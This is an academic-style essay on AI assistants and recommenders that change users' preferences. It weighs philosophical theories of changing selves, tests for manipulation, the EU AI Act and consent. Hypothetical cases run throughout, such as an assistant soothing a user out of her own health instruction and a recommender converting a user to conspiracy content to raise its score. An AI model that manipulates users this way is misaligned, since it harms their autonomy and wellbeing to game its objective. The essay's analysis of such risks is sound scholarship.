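Philosophers have mostly considered what people should do about their own changing preferences when no one else is steering those preferences. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks whether it is irrational to give no weight to one's past desires. People hold many desires only on the condition that they last. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to only if she will still feel like it then. But Parfit also imagines that for years he wanted to be a poet, whether or not the desire lasted, and that he has since lost it. Few people would say that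 his strong past desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

Carroll and colleagues compare initial reward with what Parfit calls the present-aim theory, on which it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. They add that the match may hold only if the system keeps replanning from the person's current preferences. Otherwise, ten years later, the system would still be acting on the person's past desires, like someone in Parfit's example who writes poems only because he once wanted to be a poet.

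Alice's case is harder to dismiss than that of Parfit's poet. She told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, so she meant that wish to hold even if she changed her mind. Nobody gained when the poet lost his ambition, whereas Alice lost her wish because soothing her raised the assistant's score. It would be odd to discount a desire because someone stood to gain from getting rid of it.

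In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) counts past desires as well as present and future ones. He holds that the most prudent life is one in which a person has always acted so as to best coordinate and satisfy all of them. He concedes that to apply this when acting, a person would need extraordinary knowledge of her life, including the ways it might have gone. A system that influences people has a further difficulty, because it must predict the desires it will have to coordinate while also partly determining what they will be.

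In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone deciding whether to get married. If she marries, she will prefer being unmarried, and if she stays unmarried, she will prefer being married. Bykvist argues that we should count how she feels about a life while she is leading it and ignore how she would have felt about a life she never led.

Suppose a man would prefer being married to being single, whether or not he married, but would hate his life if he married and love it if he didn't. Bykvist thinks he should stay single despite his preference. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that such cases threaten to make our ideas of well-being incoherent, if preferences determine what is better for a person and desires determine what is good for her.

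Bykvist's 2006 rule gives a good answer for Derek, who would hate the poet's life while leading it. But by the same reasoning, the system should convert Bob, who would love the conspiracy theorist's life while leading it. Carroll and colleagues object that the rule relies on future selves' judgments of their lives, which are doubtful if someone has manipulated them. Bykvist was writing about a person choosing for herself, who has no motive to turn herself into someone who is easy to please.

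### Which opinions about a life count?

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, offers a distinction that helps to explain why Bob's early objection matters. She starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which someone favours adventure when young and quiet when old. He has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age, and each self has an opinion about both periods:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
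|---|---|---|
| Young self's score | 10 | −5 |
| Old self's score | −3 | 7 |

Several of the eight objectives can be computed by adding cells from this grid. Real-time reward scores each period by the opinion held at the time, giving 10 + 7 = 17. Initial reward uses the young self's row, giving 5, and final reward uses the old self's row, giving 4.

In a later paper (2022), Bykvist defends using only the 10 and the 7 to measure how well someone is doing in each period, since a time can be good for him only if it resonates with him then. Suppose a young man dislikes his youth (−2) and looks forward to old age (2). When old, he dislikes his youth (−4) and likes his old age (4). Each self's scores add up to zero, so adding them would imply that he was equally well off at both times, although his life seems to have improved.

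Moreno replies that the answer depends on the kind of opinion. A young woman who loves grapes, but knows she will dislike them when she is old, is happy to let her old self decide whether to have any. Her opinion about grapes in old age is counterfactual, in that she would enjoy them if she had them now, and it can be ignored. But she may also have an actual opinion about her later life. If it pains her now that she will one day own a certain ring, Moreno sees no reason to leave that out when asking how well off she is now. In Bykvist's example, the young man's hope may be part of what makes his youth bearable.

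Natural Bob's opinion is of the second sort. He dislikes conspiracy content today, and he also wants the system never to show it to him, even if he comes to like it. A rule that uses only the opinion he holds at the time ignores a preference he really has.

When Bob skips a conspiracy video, a system that learns from clicks gets evidence of what he wants this evening, but not of how he feels about becoming someone who would watch it. A developer who learns his tastes once and applies them to the next ten years treats every skipped video as a standing objection, which is right for the conspiracy videos but wrong for the grapes.

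### What weight should a self the system creates have?

Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* gives a more flexible answer. When someone's values change over time, he argues, she should choose by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. In the shorthand used for the eight objectives, with w(θ) as the weight of the self in state θ, she should maximise

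Σ w(θ) × r_t(θ), added up over all her selves and all the steps

None of the eight objectives is quite a weighted combination of the preferences of a person's different selves. The weights could reflect how close she feels to each self, and a self could count a little without having a veto.

The theory is meant for people making their own decisions. When a system chooses for them, the weights become the main problem, as Bob's payoffs show. If natural and influenced Bob each get half the weight, a step of conspiracy content is worth (−100 + 100)/2 = 0, and a step of doing nothing is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Equal weighting therefore favors converting him, as does any weighting that gives influenced Bob more than about 35%.

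Counting influenced Bob when the system does nothing may seem unfair, since he then never exists. We could instead weight each self by the share of time for which it exists. If the system does nothing for ten steps, Bob is in his natural state throughout, and the total is 100. If it shows him conspiracy content for ten steps, he is natural for the first step and influenced for the other nine. Each step is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, for a total of 800. These are the same totals as under real-time reward. Because the system controls which selves exist and for how long, it controls the weights, and it gains by keeping Bob in a state where he scores things highly.

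Designers could give no weight to any self that the system creates. That would protect Bob but harm Derek, because the assistant also creates the unhappy poet. If the poet's misery has no weight, only the ambitious Derek's preferences count, and he becomes a poet. It would also mean that when a tutor teaches pupils to love something, their love of it could never count in its favour.

Both cases would go better under an asymmetric rule that counts the complaints of a self the system creates against the policy that creates it, but gives that self's approval no weight. The unhappy poet's complaints would then protect Derek, and influenced Bob's enthusiasm would not justify converting Bob. The drawback is that the rule would also ignore Diana's gratitude after exercising, and that of anyone else who would be glad of a change she didn't want beforehand. None of these thinkers proposes this rule,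 and it would need to define a complaint, since influenced Bob complains loudly whenever the system stops.

Perhaps the person herself should set the weights. Pettigrew distinguishes a person's values at a given time from her overall values, which give some weight to her other selves and should guide her decisions. Carroll and colleagues raise difficulties with using this for AI. If the weights can be revised at every decision, even sensible weights can produce inconsistent plans. Natural Bob might give his influenced self a weight of 10%, and the system would leave him alone. If he then came across conspiracy content elsewhere, influenced Bob might give himself 90%, and the system would start showing him such content.

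The weights may also overlap with the scores. Natural Bob's score of −100 for conspiracy content may already reflect how much he cares about the happiness of the man he would become. Weighting the scores would then count the same concern twice.

Fixing the weights at the beginning would keep the plan consistent, but it would give the first self permanent control. The therapy user who endorsed his unhealthy thoughts would set the weights even for a later self who might have outgrown those thoughts. The philosopher L. A. Paul, who had argued that decisions that change the self have no rational basis, was not convinced by Pettigrew's solution either, but Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward.

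### Serving a role instead of a set of preferences

All these proposals have the system serve some combination of the person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, argues against this because preferences change and depend on context, so they can't be the target for a system that helps with all areas of life. It proposes that a system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, that a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

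According to the paper, people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are not the most basic facts about what matters to someone. When Alice starts ordering fast food, her values may or may not have changed. She may have decided, for reasons she could give, that a shorter and more enjoyable life suits her better. Or she may value her health as much as ever but have stopped thinking about it because the assistant kept soothing her. A good assistant would give more weight to a change in her values than to a change in her habits alone.

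Observing more of Alice's orders would therefore not help designers much, but asking her why she orders as she does might. If the assistant has soothed her for months, though, some of the reasons she gives may have come from it.

Roles also make room for influence without requiring a formula for it. People already expect a personal trainer to push and a newsreader not to, which would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's even with identical payoffs. But roles help only in the cases their standards cover. Lawyers and doctors have had centuries to work out whether to follow a client's or patient's earlier instructions or the present ones, and they still disagree. An assistant that talks to someone every day for years has no such tradition behind it, so whoever writes its standards still has to decide which of Alice's changing preferences it should follow.

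### How closely should AI track changing norms?

Standards change too, and an AI system that holds people to old ones could slow the change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this risk with a simulation of 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, and another represents the values that work best in their present circumstances. These ideal values differ somewhat between communities, drift over time and occasionally jump.

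At each step, a person's values change through a little random exploration, a pull towards her neighbours' values, learning from her surroundings, and a pull from her assistant. The assistant models her values as a running average of her past values, so it pulls her towards what she used to value. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull "alignment strength", but acknowledge that it actually measures influence.

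For one person and one assistant under steady drift, they derive how far her values fall behind the ideal ones:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here v is the speed at which the ideal values move, w is how quickly she learns from her surroundings, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model of her. With the researchers' default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.04 without the assistant's pull and 0.08 with it. If α rises to 0.5, the lag is 0.24. Tomašev and colleagues prove that under these conditions any increase in α increases the lag, so even a weak fixed pull adds to it.

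The distance between the person and her assistant's model of her is v / λ, which is 0.02 whatever the assistant's strength. So the assistant seems to fit her equally well whether she is slightly or badly out of date. The researchers call this a trust trap. In the simulation, people stop using an assistant that misjudges their values, but not one that has fallen behind along with them. When the ideal values jumped by 1.5 units, a population with weak assistants (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, but one with strong assistants (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using them heavily.

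The damage also reaches society's ideal values if those values follow what people think. If they move towards the average person's values as quickly as people learn from their surroundings, then under the researchers' formula the drift runs at half its original speed without any pull from assistants, and at a third of that original speed with the default pull.

Updating the model faster, with a larger λ, reduces the extra lag. Tomašev and colleagues also try weakening the pull whenever a person is far from the ideal values. This frees her to adapt after a jump, but unless the assistant's model also speeds up, it stays near her old values and later pulls her partway back. Remedies that depend on her distance from the ideal values require a way to measure it, which the simulation has and a real assistant doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues say that designers would have to rely on indirect signals.

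They interpret their result through Pettigrew's theory. An assistant that learns only from someone's history gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones. But the simulation can't show that future selves deserve more weight, because it assumes that moving towards the ideal values is always right, so anything that delays people counts as a loss. The researchers call this a notable limitation, and give the erosion of human rights protections as a change that people might do well to resist. In that case, an assistant that learns only from history would be more useful because it would slow the change.

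The simulation also leaves out the incentive that caused the trouble with Bob. Its assistants have no objective and gain nothing when someone's values change, so they can safely follow those changes as quickly as possible. A recommender that updated its picture of Bob that quickly would serve conspiracy content as soon as he began to like it, and if it planned a few steps ahead, it would gain by making him like it. The results are a better argument against freezing people's values than for following those values however they change.

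## Which ways of changing someone's preferences are acceptable?

Diana, the tired exerciser, and Bob, the conspiracy theorist, have the same payoffs, so no rule based only on payoffs can allow her trainer's nudges but forbid his videos. Another approach is to judge how the change came about. Teachers, therapists and friends who argue well change what people want, and people often go to them for that reason. Partly because of this, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reject a proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

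The tests that researchers and philosophers have proposed are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose that Alice had never asked for help with her eating, but her assistant turned her towards a healthier diet anyway. After three months she likes vegetables and rarely wants a burger. The assistant could have done this by argument, telling her openly that it thought she should eat better, explaining how food affected her illness and answering her objections. It could have done it by framing, saying only true things but picking whichever wording worked best, such as "one in ten people who eat like this have a heart attack" instead of "nine in ten don't". Or it could have used selective silence, leaving fast food out whenever she asked where to eat and never mentioning evidence that an occasional burger would do her little harm.

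### Asking people how they want to change

The most direct test is to ask Alice. Designers could ask her about two kinds of preference that Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Her meta-preferences are about which preferences she has, such as a wish that she liked vegetables. Her preference-change preferences are about how her preferences change. For example, she might be happy to acquire the taste by learning to cook but not by hypnosis.

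Franklin and colleagues also explain why preference change is often hard to see. In their framework, preferences respond to the options available, what a person can do and what she has done before. People tend to prefer what they find easy, and they often do something first and come to like it later. An assistant that taught Alice three quick recipes might change her tastes without discussing her health.

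*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that recommenders need to know users' preferences about their own preferences, because penalties and path-specific objectives can't distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. It proposes that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask her before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The recommender could also show her its estimate of her preferences. If her history wrongly suggested a passion for 1970s musicals, she could say so, and the system would treat that part of her history as an anomaly.

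The proposal depends on predictions that nobody can yet make. A single video also presumably changes most people too little to justify a warning. Ashton and Franklin concede, too, that a recommender could first change the user's meta-preferences and then change her tastes with her permission. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too.

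Under this test, Alice's own judgment decides which ways of influencing her diet are acceptable. She might welcome arguments and resent an assistant that left out burgers without telling her, or she might find it unbearable to be lectured about her heart and prefer that the assistant quietly stop mentioning burgers. But asking her would change the quiet method, because once she knows the restaurant list is incomplete, she can ask for the rest.

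Designers need to ask a person which ways of changing her preferences she accepts, even if they can work out what she would want after calm, well-informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues point out that trusting calm reflection is itself a meta-preference (a preference about one's preferences), and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

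Most people would say they don't want to be manipulated, but philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), most theories define it in one of three ways: as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. An influential theory of the first kind comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On this definition, selective silence is plainly manipulation and open argument is not. Framing usually counts too, because few people notice that a sentence could have been worded differently.

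Ashton and Franklin side instead with Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who hold that people can be manipulated by a method they can see and understand. The encyclopedia's everyday examples include guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging, none of which is hidden.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) think influence probably has to be hidden to count as manipulation. If someone knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. These categories don't handle nagging well. They describe coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option, but a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone can still refuse. A parent who gives in to get some peace has been neither persuaded nor, in this sense, coerced.

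The dispute matters to designers because it determines how much a disclosure notice achieves. If manipulation has to be hidden, a notice that the assistant words things to encourage healthy eating would remove most of the objection to the framing. If Benn and Lazar are right, a framing that exploits a bias in Alice's reasoning can still manipulate her after she has read the notice.

Every fact needs some wording. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. Defenders of framing argue that choosing the more persuasive one may therefore be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to riding a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

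Changing someone's preferences can be unacceptable even if you tell them only the truth. As Carroll and colleagues note, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. Selectively leaving out facts has the same effect.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden and looks at why the influencer chose the method. On this view, manipulation is influence towards a goal by means that the influencer did not choose in order to reveal reasons to the other person. If training rewarded the assistant for whatever changed Alice's orders, it argues because arguing worked, and it would have used guilt if guilt had worked better. Klenk's test then seems to count even its open arguments as manipulation. An assistant trained to explain things well could say exactly the same words and pass, so a transcript wouldn't reveal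 which assistant Alice had talked to.

Carroll and colleagues propose four questions about a system, without settling on a definition. They ask whether its training gives it an incentive to influence people, whether it has intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. In their sense, a system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective, and this makes no claim that it has a mind. One way to check for intent is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. If Alice became immune to framing and the assistant switched to leaving things out, that would be evidence of intent.

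Covertness and harm are harder to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing Alice with how she would have been without the influence, and if it gave her a healthier diet, she would probably have been worse off without it. If manipulation has to be harmful, none of the three methods counts as manipulation, unless going around her judgement is itself a harm.

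### What the preference's history shows

A related set of tests comes from philosophers who ask whether a desire is a person's own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, examines an account by John Christman, on which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

- she did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention
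- her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception

Under these conditions, a hidden influence can be acceptable. If Alice would not have minded discovering the missing burgers, and nothing was clouding her judgement, her new taste is her own. It is hard to know whether she would have minded, especially after three months that have changed how she feels about burgers. Designers could tell a random half of new users about the method and count how many object, but the average would not show whether Alice would have objected.

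The conditions also concern only how the desire developed. A diet that Alice took up for good reasons would still meet them after it had become an obsession she couldn't think about sensibly. Mele reports that Christman came to think the conditions should also require present rationality, and calls this a step in a promising direction.

Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, the fox would have lost nothing. Elster objects that the fox's wants changed only because the grapes were out of reach, through a process the fox had no part in. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. Franklin and colleagues draw a similar line, accepting learning and character planning but rejecting induced addiction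 and changes whose cause the person can't understand.

If the system left burgers off its list, Alice might stop wanting them, as the fox stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach. One way to check is to put burgers back on the list and see whether she wants them again. Ordinary recommenders raise the same worry because they show each user only a few items out of millions. Any taste a user develops there is partly an adaptation to what the system showed, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

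Nora Ammann calls a preference change "legitimate" if it comes about in an acceptable way, whatever the person ends up valuing. In her examples, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz and listens attentively for weeks until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Ammann suggests the two cases differ in how far each person determined the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley, who grows obsessed with jazz after a platform's recommender keeps serving videos about it, falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to love jazz, and the platform may have made it harder to stop.

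Ammann's 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, adds the risk that AI systems may prevent legitimate changes in preferences, which definitions of manipulation leave out. An assistant that kept Alice on fast food by never mentioning her health could be at fault even though her preferences stayed the same.

Requiring that people be able to change course is attractive, but in Carroll and colleagues' (2024) original example, Alice deliberately chose a process she couldn't redirect. Her preferences about how her own preferences change support honouring that choice, while Ammann's test counts against it.

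| Test | Argument | Framing | Selective silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's preference-change preferences | Up to Alice | Up to Alice | Up to Alice, but asking her may end the silence |
| Susser and colleagues | Acceptable | Manipulative, unless she could easily notice it | Manipulative |
| Benn and Lazar | Acceptable | Manipulative if it exploits a bias, even openly | Manipulative if it undermines her ability to choose |
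| Klenk | Depends on why the assistant argues | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Christman | Her own desire | Her own, if she would not have resisted | Her own, if she would not have resisted |
| Elster | No objection | No objection | Suspect |
| Ammann | Legitimate | Unclear | Illegitimate, unless she can notice and change it |

Open argument does best on these tests, and only Klenk's test and Alice's own wishes could count against it. But several of the tests favour people who like to deliberate. An assistant built to pass those tests would explain itself at length to everyone, including users who would rather have a shorter menu.

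### Five criteria, and what they would take to measure

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, is the most detailed attempt to turn such ideas into limits on a system. It treats a person's preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A system may pursue its estimate of her well-being only in ways that meet five conditions. One condition is a budget on how far and how fast the system may shift her preferences. The change in diet uses up the same amount of this budget whichever method produced it, provided her preferences shift equally far and equally fast.

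Another condition, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers. If D_t measures how far the layers disagree at step t, the discounted total has to stay under some tolerance ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

Kanwal and Tran suggest several measures of disagreement, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Measured in bits, it is 0 when two layers give every choice the same probability and 1 when they have no possible choice in common. Suppose Alice would choose a burger 80% of the time going by her cravings and 20% going by her values. The divergence is 0.28. If the assistant reduces the first figure to 30%, the divergence falls to 0.01. If the assistant instead leaves her cravings alone and soothes her until she would also choose the burger 80% of the time going by her values, it falls to 0. Kanwal and Tran have in mind goals that change to support deeper commitments, but the measure also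 falls when the commitments change to fit the goals. Other conditions, such as the influence budget, would have to rule out the soothing.

Reflective endorsement requires that the person isn't too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end. A survey could measure this, and all three versions of the diet would pass if she were glad of the result. But her gladness may not be good evidence, since the assistant helped to produce it.

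Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest criterion to measure. It requires that the system not increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape the person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran restrict this to facts, leaving out moral disagreement, and advise caution where the evidence is poor. Suppose Alice's real risk of a heart attack is 10%, she initially believed it was 5%, and the assistant's framing raised her estimate to 30%. Her error has grown from 5 points to 20, so the framing fails. Selectively leaving out information may pass, because it need not make any of her beliefs less accurate.

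Of the conditions, empowerment best distinguishes the silence from argument and is the most likely to rule the silence out. Under this condition, a system should favour keeping a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants or her preferences are unstable. Researchers usually measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect the situations she can reach. Kanwal and Tran say this isn't enough when a system can also change her beliefs and preferences, but they give no formula that takes this into account, so designers would find empowerment the hardest condition to compute.

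Designers using the framework must choose the tolerances, distance measures and baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements. They cite research showing that people often construct preferences while answering a question, so an assistant that regularly surveyed Alice to measure her cravings and values would also influence them.

### What European law forbids

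The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative AI systems outright. Franklin and colleagues quoted an early draft that covered only subliminal techniques causing physical or psychological harm. The final wording of Article 5 is broader, and the main ban applies when four things are true:

- the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
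- its objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision
- she therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others

A companion clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it too applies only if the harm is significant. Both bans have applied since February 2025 and remain in force in December 2026. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amendment that took effect in July added a ban on "nudification" apps and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Neither change narrows the ban on manipulation.

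The EU AI Act's word "purposefully" is hard to apply to systems that learn their methods. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, connect it to intent in the sense of planning, which separates systems that plan to manipulate people from those that do so incidentally. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent based on the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, as negligence law does with harm, but concedes that this gets harder when a system acts independently of its designers. The Act covers distorting effects that nobody intended, but only if the techniques are subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

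The ban does not cover a change of preference that involves no harmful decision. All three versions of the healthier diet are therefore lawful under it, including the silent one that most of the philosophical tests reject. The ban is more likely to cover the assistant that soothed Alice into a fast-food habit, because she ordered meals she would otherwise have refused and the damage to her health could be significant. A court would still have to decide whether soothing her was a manipulative technique and whether it impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

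The Act would be much harder to apply to recommenders that shift opinions by a few points, because it requires significant harm and a change of opinion on immigration isn't obviously a harm to anyone. It could more plausibly cover harms that build up slowly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of someone who keeps scrolling when she would rather stop. Each evening she loses only the chance to do the laundry, but over time she may lose years. The preamble's passage on exploiting vulnerable people states that harms can accumulate. Even so, someone would have to prove that the system caused the loss, and one user's record rarely shows what she would have done without it.

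## Can consent be trusted once the system has influenced it?

The EU's ban on manipulation depends mainly on harm, but most people would also want to know whether the person had agreed. If Alice tells her assistant that it may try to change her eating habits, and which methods it may use, even the selective silence becomes easier to defend. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) calls consent's power to make an act permissible "moral magic".

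In medical ethics, consent requires that a person has the relevant information, is capable of deciding, and makes the decision without being controlled by someone else. A patient who agrees to a knee operation can usually meet all three conditions, partly because the operation doesn't alter her judgement, as a change in preferences would. Before such a change, Alice may lack the relevant information because she has never been the person she would become. Once the change is under way, the assistant may already be shaping her answers. Afterwards she knows what the change is like, but it may have shaped her opinion of it.

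### Agreeing to become someone else

L. A. Paul argues that people often can't know enough beforehand. Her main example is having a first child. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from the usual advice to imagine life with and without a child and pick the better one. Decision theory turns this into a calculation. For each option, a person multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total.

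Paul thinks a childless person can't fill in the values. She borrows a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees something red, she doesn't know what seeing red is like, so she can't know how much she will enjoy it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches something a person can't learn any other way. Having a child is usually personally transformative too, meaning it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul concludes that it isn't rational to choose either way based on guesses about what parenthood will be like.

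Alice has eaten burgers before, so her case is milder than Mary's. What she can't easily imagine is eating them every night without worrying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several replies to Paul. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) imagine a mystery box. Everyone who has looked inside had a good experience that they can't describe, so it seems rational to look, even though nobody can know beforehand what it will be like. Harman's *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015) argues that a woman deciding whether to have a child can rely on what parents say about the value of their lives. Other critics think people can imagine more than Paul allows, because someone who has looked after a much younger brother, for example, already knows part of what parenthood is like. Villiger's review of the debate, *Transformative Experience*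 (2024), cites a meta-analysis in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's word isn't choosing authentically, because she isn't going by her own sense of what the life would be like. Pettigrew, a critic, calls this the "Authenticity Reply". Authenticity may be a good standard for deciding how to live, but consent doesn't require that much. A patient can consent to her first general anaesthetic without knowing what it feels like. According to Villiger, ethicists ask that she have relevant beliefs about the consequences, and she can get those from a doctor.

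Even this weaker standard causes problems when a treatment changes the patient's values. Psychedelic-assisted therapy can do so, and some ethicists doubt that anyone can give informed consent to it. Others reply that a more thorough consent process would be enough, since nobody questions consent to ordinary psychotherapy, which also changes people. Villiger notes that speed may explain the difference, since psychotherapy changes people slowly and a patient presumably has time to notice and stop.

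An assistant also works slowly, but unlike a therapy patient, someone who installs one to manage her calendar does not expect it to change her. The philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd call a transformation involuntary if people choose the action that leads to it without considering that it might change them. Much of what assistants and recommenders do to people probably belongs in this category, and users who consented to the product were not asked about the change.

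Companies could at least give people the facts. OpenAI could tell new ChatGPT users about the 28-day trial it ran with Shi and colleagues, in which personal conversations moved people towards confiding in an AI. But this average result may not apply to a particular user. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose 50% of mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have one doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. A lonely user may likewise belong, without knowing it, to a group that shifts much more than average.

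### Can an earlier self bind a later one?

Alice went beyond consent by telling her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Her instruction is a Ulysses contract, an arrangement in which someone restricts their own future choices. The name comes from Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

The economist Thomas Schelling describes the general problem in the lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*. Someone knows that her preferences will be different when the time comes to act. If she could make a binding choice now, she would choose differently from how she expects to choose later. His examples include panicking, stage fright and spending on binges.

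Most of Schelling's reversals are over within hours. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) considers one that lasts. A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and to regard the man who asks as a different person. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent.

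Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore his begging because addiction clouds his judgement. The middle-aged Russian is of sound mind, and most people believe that such a person can always release someone from a promise made to him. Parfit suggests that the wife may still be right to feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man, who no longer exists to release her. In his view, what matters in a person's survival is connections such as memories, intentions and character traits, and these can weaken until it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

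Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning undermines the promise too. If the two men are so different that the older one can't release the wife, the younger one had no right to give away the older one's inheritance, since Parfit also holds that a promise can't bind another self. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be the person who promised. Beck adds that marriage vows end at death, so the husband's change of ideals would make her his widow, while the document gives a say only to his wife. More seriously, the older man still has many of the younger one's memories, traits and projects. She made her promise to the whole man, not only the socialist, so he keeps some right to release her.

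Other writers limit self-binding without dividing a life among several selves. In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab argues that people owe duties to themselves only as they are now, and can therefore waive them. *How should we treat our future selves?* gives the later self a "right to an open present", a claim to live by her own principles. In *Binding Future Selves*, Matsumura says that courts traditionally hold people to their agreements even if they change their minds, but now protect the later self from the earlier one's choice in certain agreements between intimates.

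There is also a practical reason to be wary of early instructions. Villiger reports that healthy people who imagine being seriously ill consistently expect lower well-being than people with serious illnesses report. Some ethicists therefore think that a directive someone writes while healthy about her future dementia may carry little moral weight.

These arguments all leave out who caused the change of mind. Suppose the Russian's wife had wanted the estates and had spent twenty years quietly talking him out of socialism. Few people would let her rely on his release, whatever they think about earlier and later selves. Likewise, an assistant that soothed Alice out of her resolution should not treat her new wishes as permission to drop her instruction. But if a medical test or a year of her own reflection changed her mind, she should be able to release the assistant from that instruction.

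These cases are hard to tell apart, but a delay helps with some of them. Alice could have the right to cancel her instruction at any time, with the cancellation taking effect two weeks later. One of Schelling's brief reversals, such as a craving on a Friday night, would then not be enough to undo the instruction, but a settled change of mind would. The delay would not protect her from months of soothing, because she would still want to cancel when the two weeks were up.

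### Consent along the way

Under Ashton and Franklin's proposal, a recommender would ask for a person's consent while it was already changing her preferences, and it would benefit if she agreed.

A company can easily test several wordings of a request for consent over a few rounds and keep the one that the most people accept. That wording may not be the one that informs people best. Even if every sentence in it were true, the system would still have some control over the decision it is asking about.

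A series of honest requests can lead a person to something they would have refused at the start. Suppose that Alice eats fast food twice a month and is always comfortable with two more meals a month than she is used to. Each month the assistant asks whether it may suggest two more, and she agrees, knowing what she is agreeing to and free to say no. After ten months she eats 22 such meals a month, though at the start she would have refused anything above four.

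People also change through small steps in ordinary life. In the encyclopedia's example, nobody is transformed by coffee with a new acquaintance or by the dinner that follows, but after decades together two people may find that the relationship has changed them in ways they couldn't have imagined. Unlike the assistant, an acquaintance seldom keeps records or chooses each step to get the next one accepted. The assistant could remind Alice each month that she began at two meals, so that she could see how far she had moved. The reminder would become less useful as she changed, because by October she would already like 20 meals a month. A ceiling she set in January would not weaken in this way.

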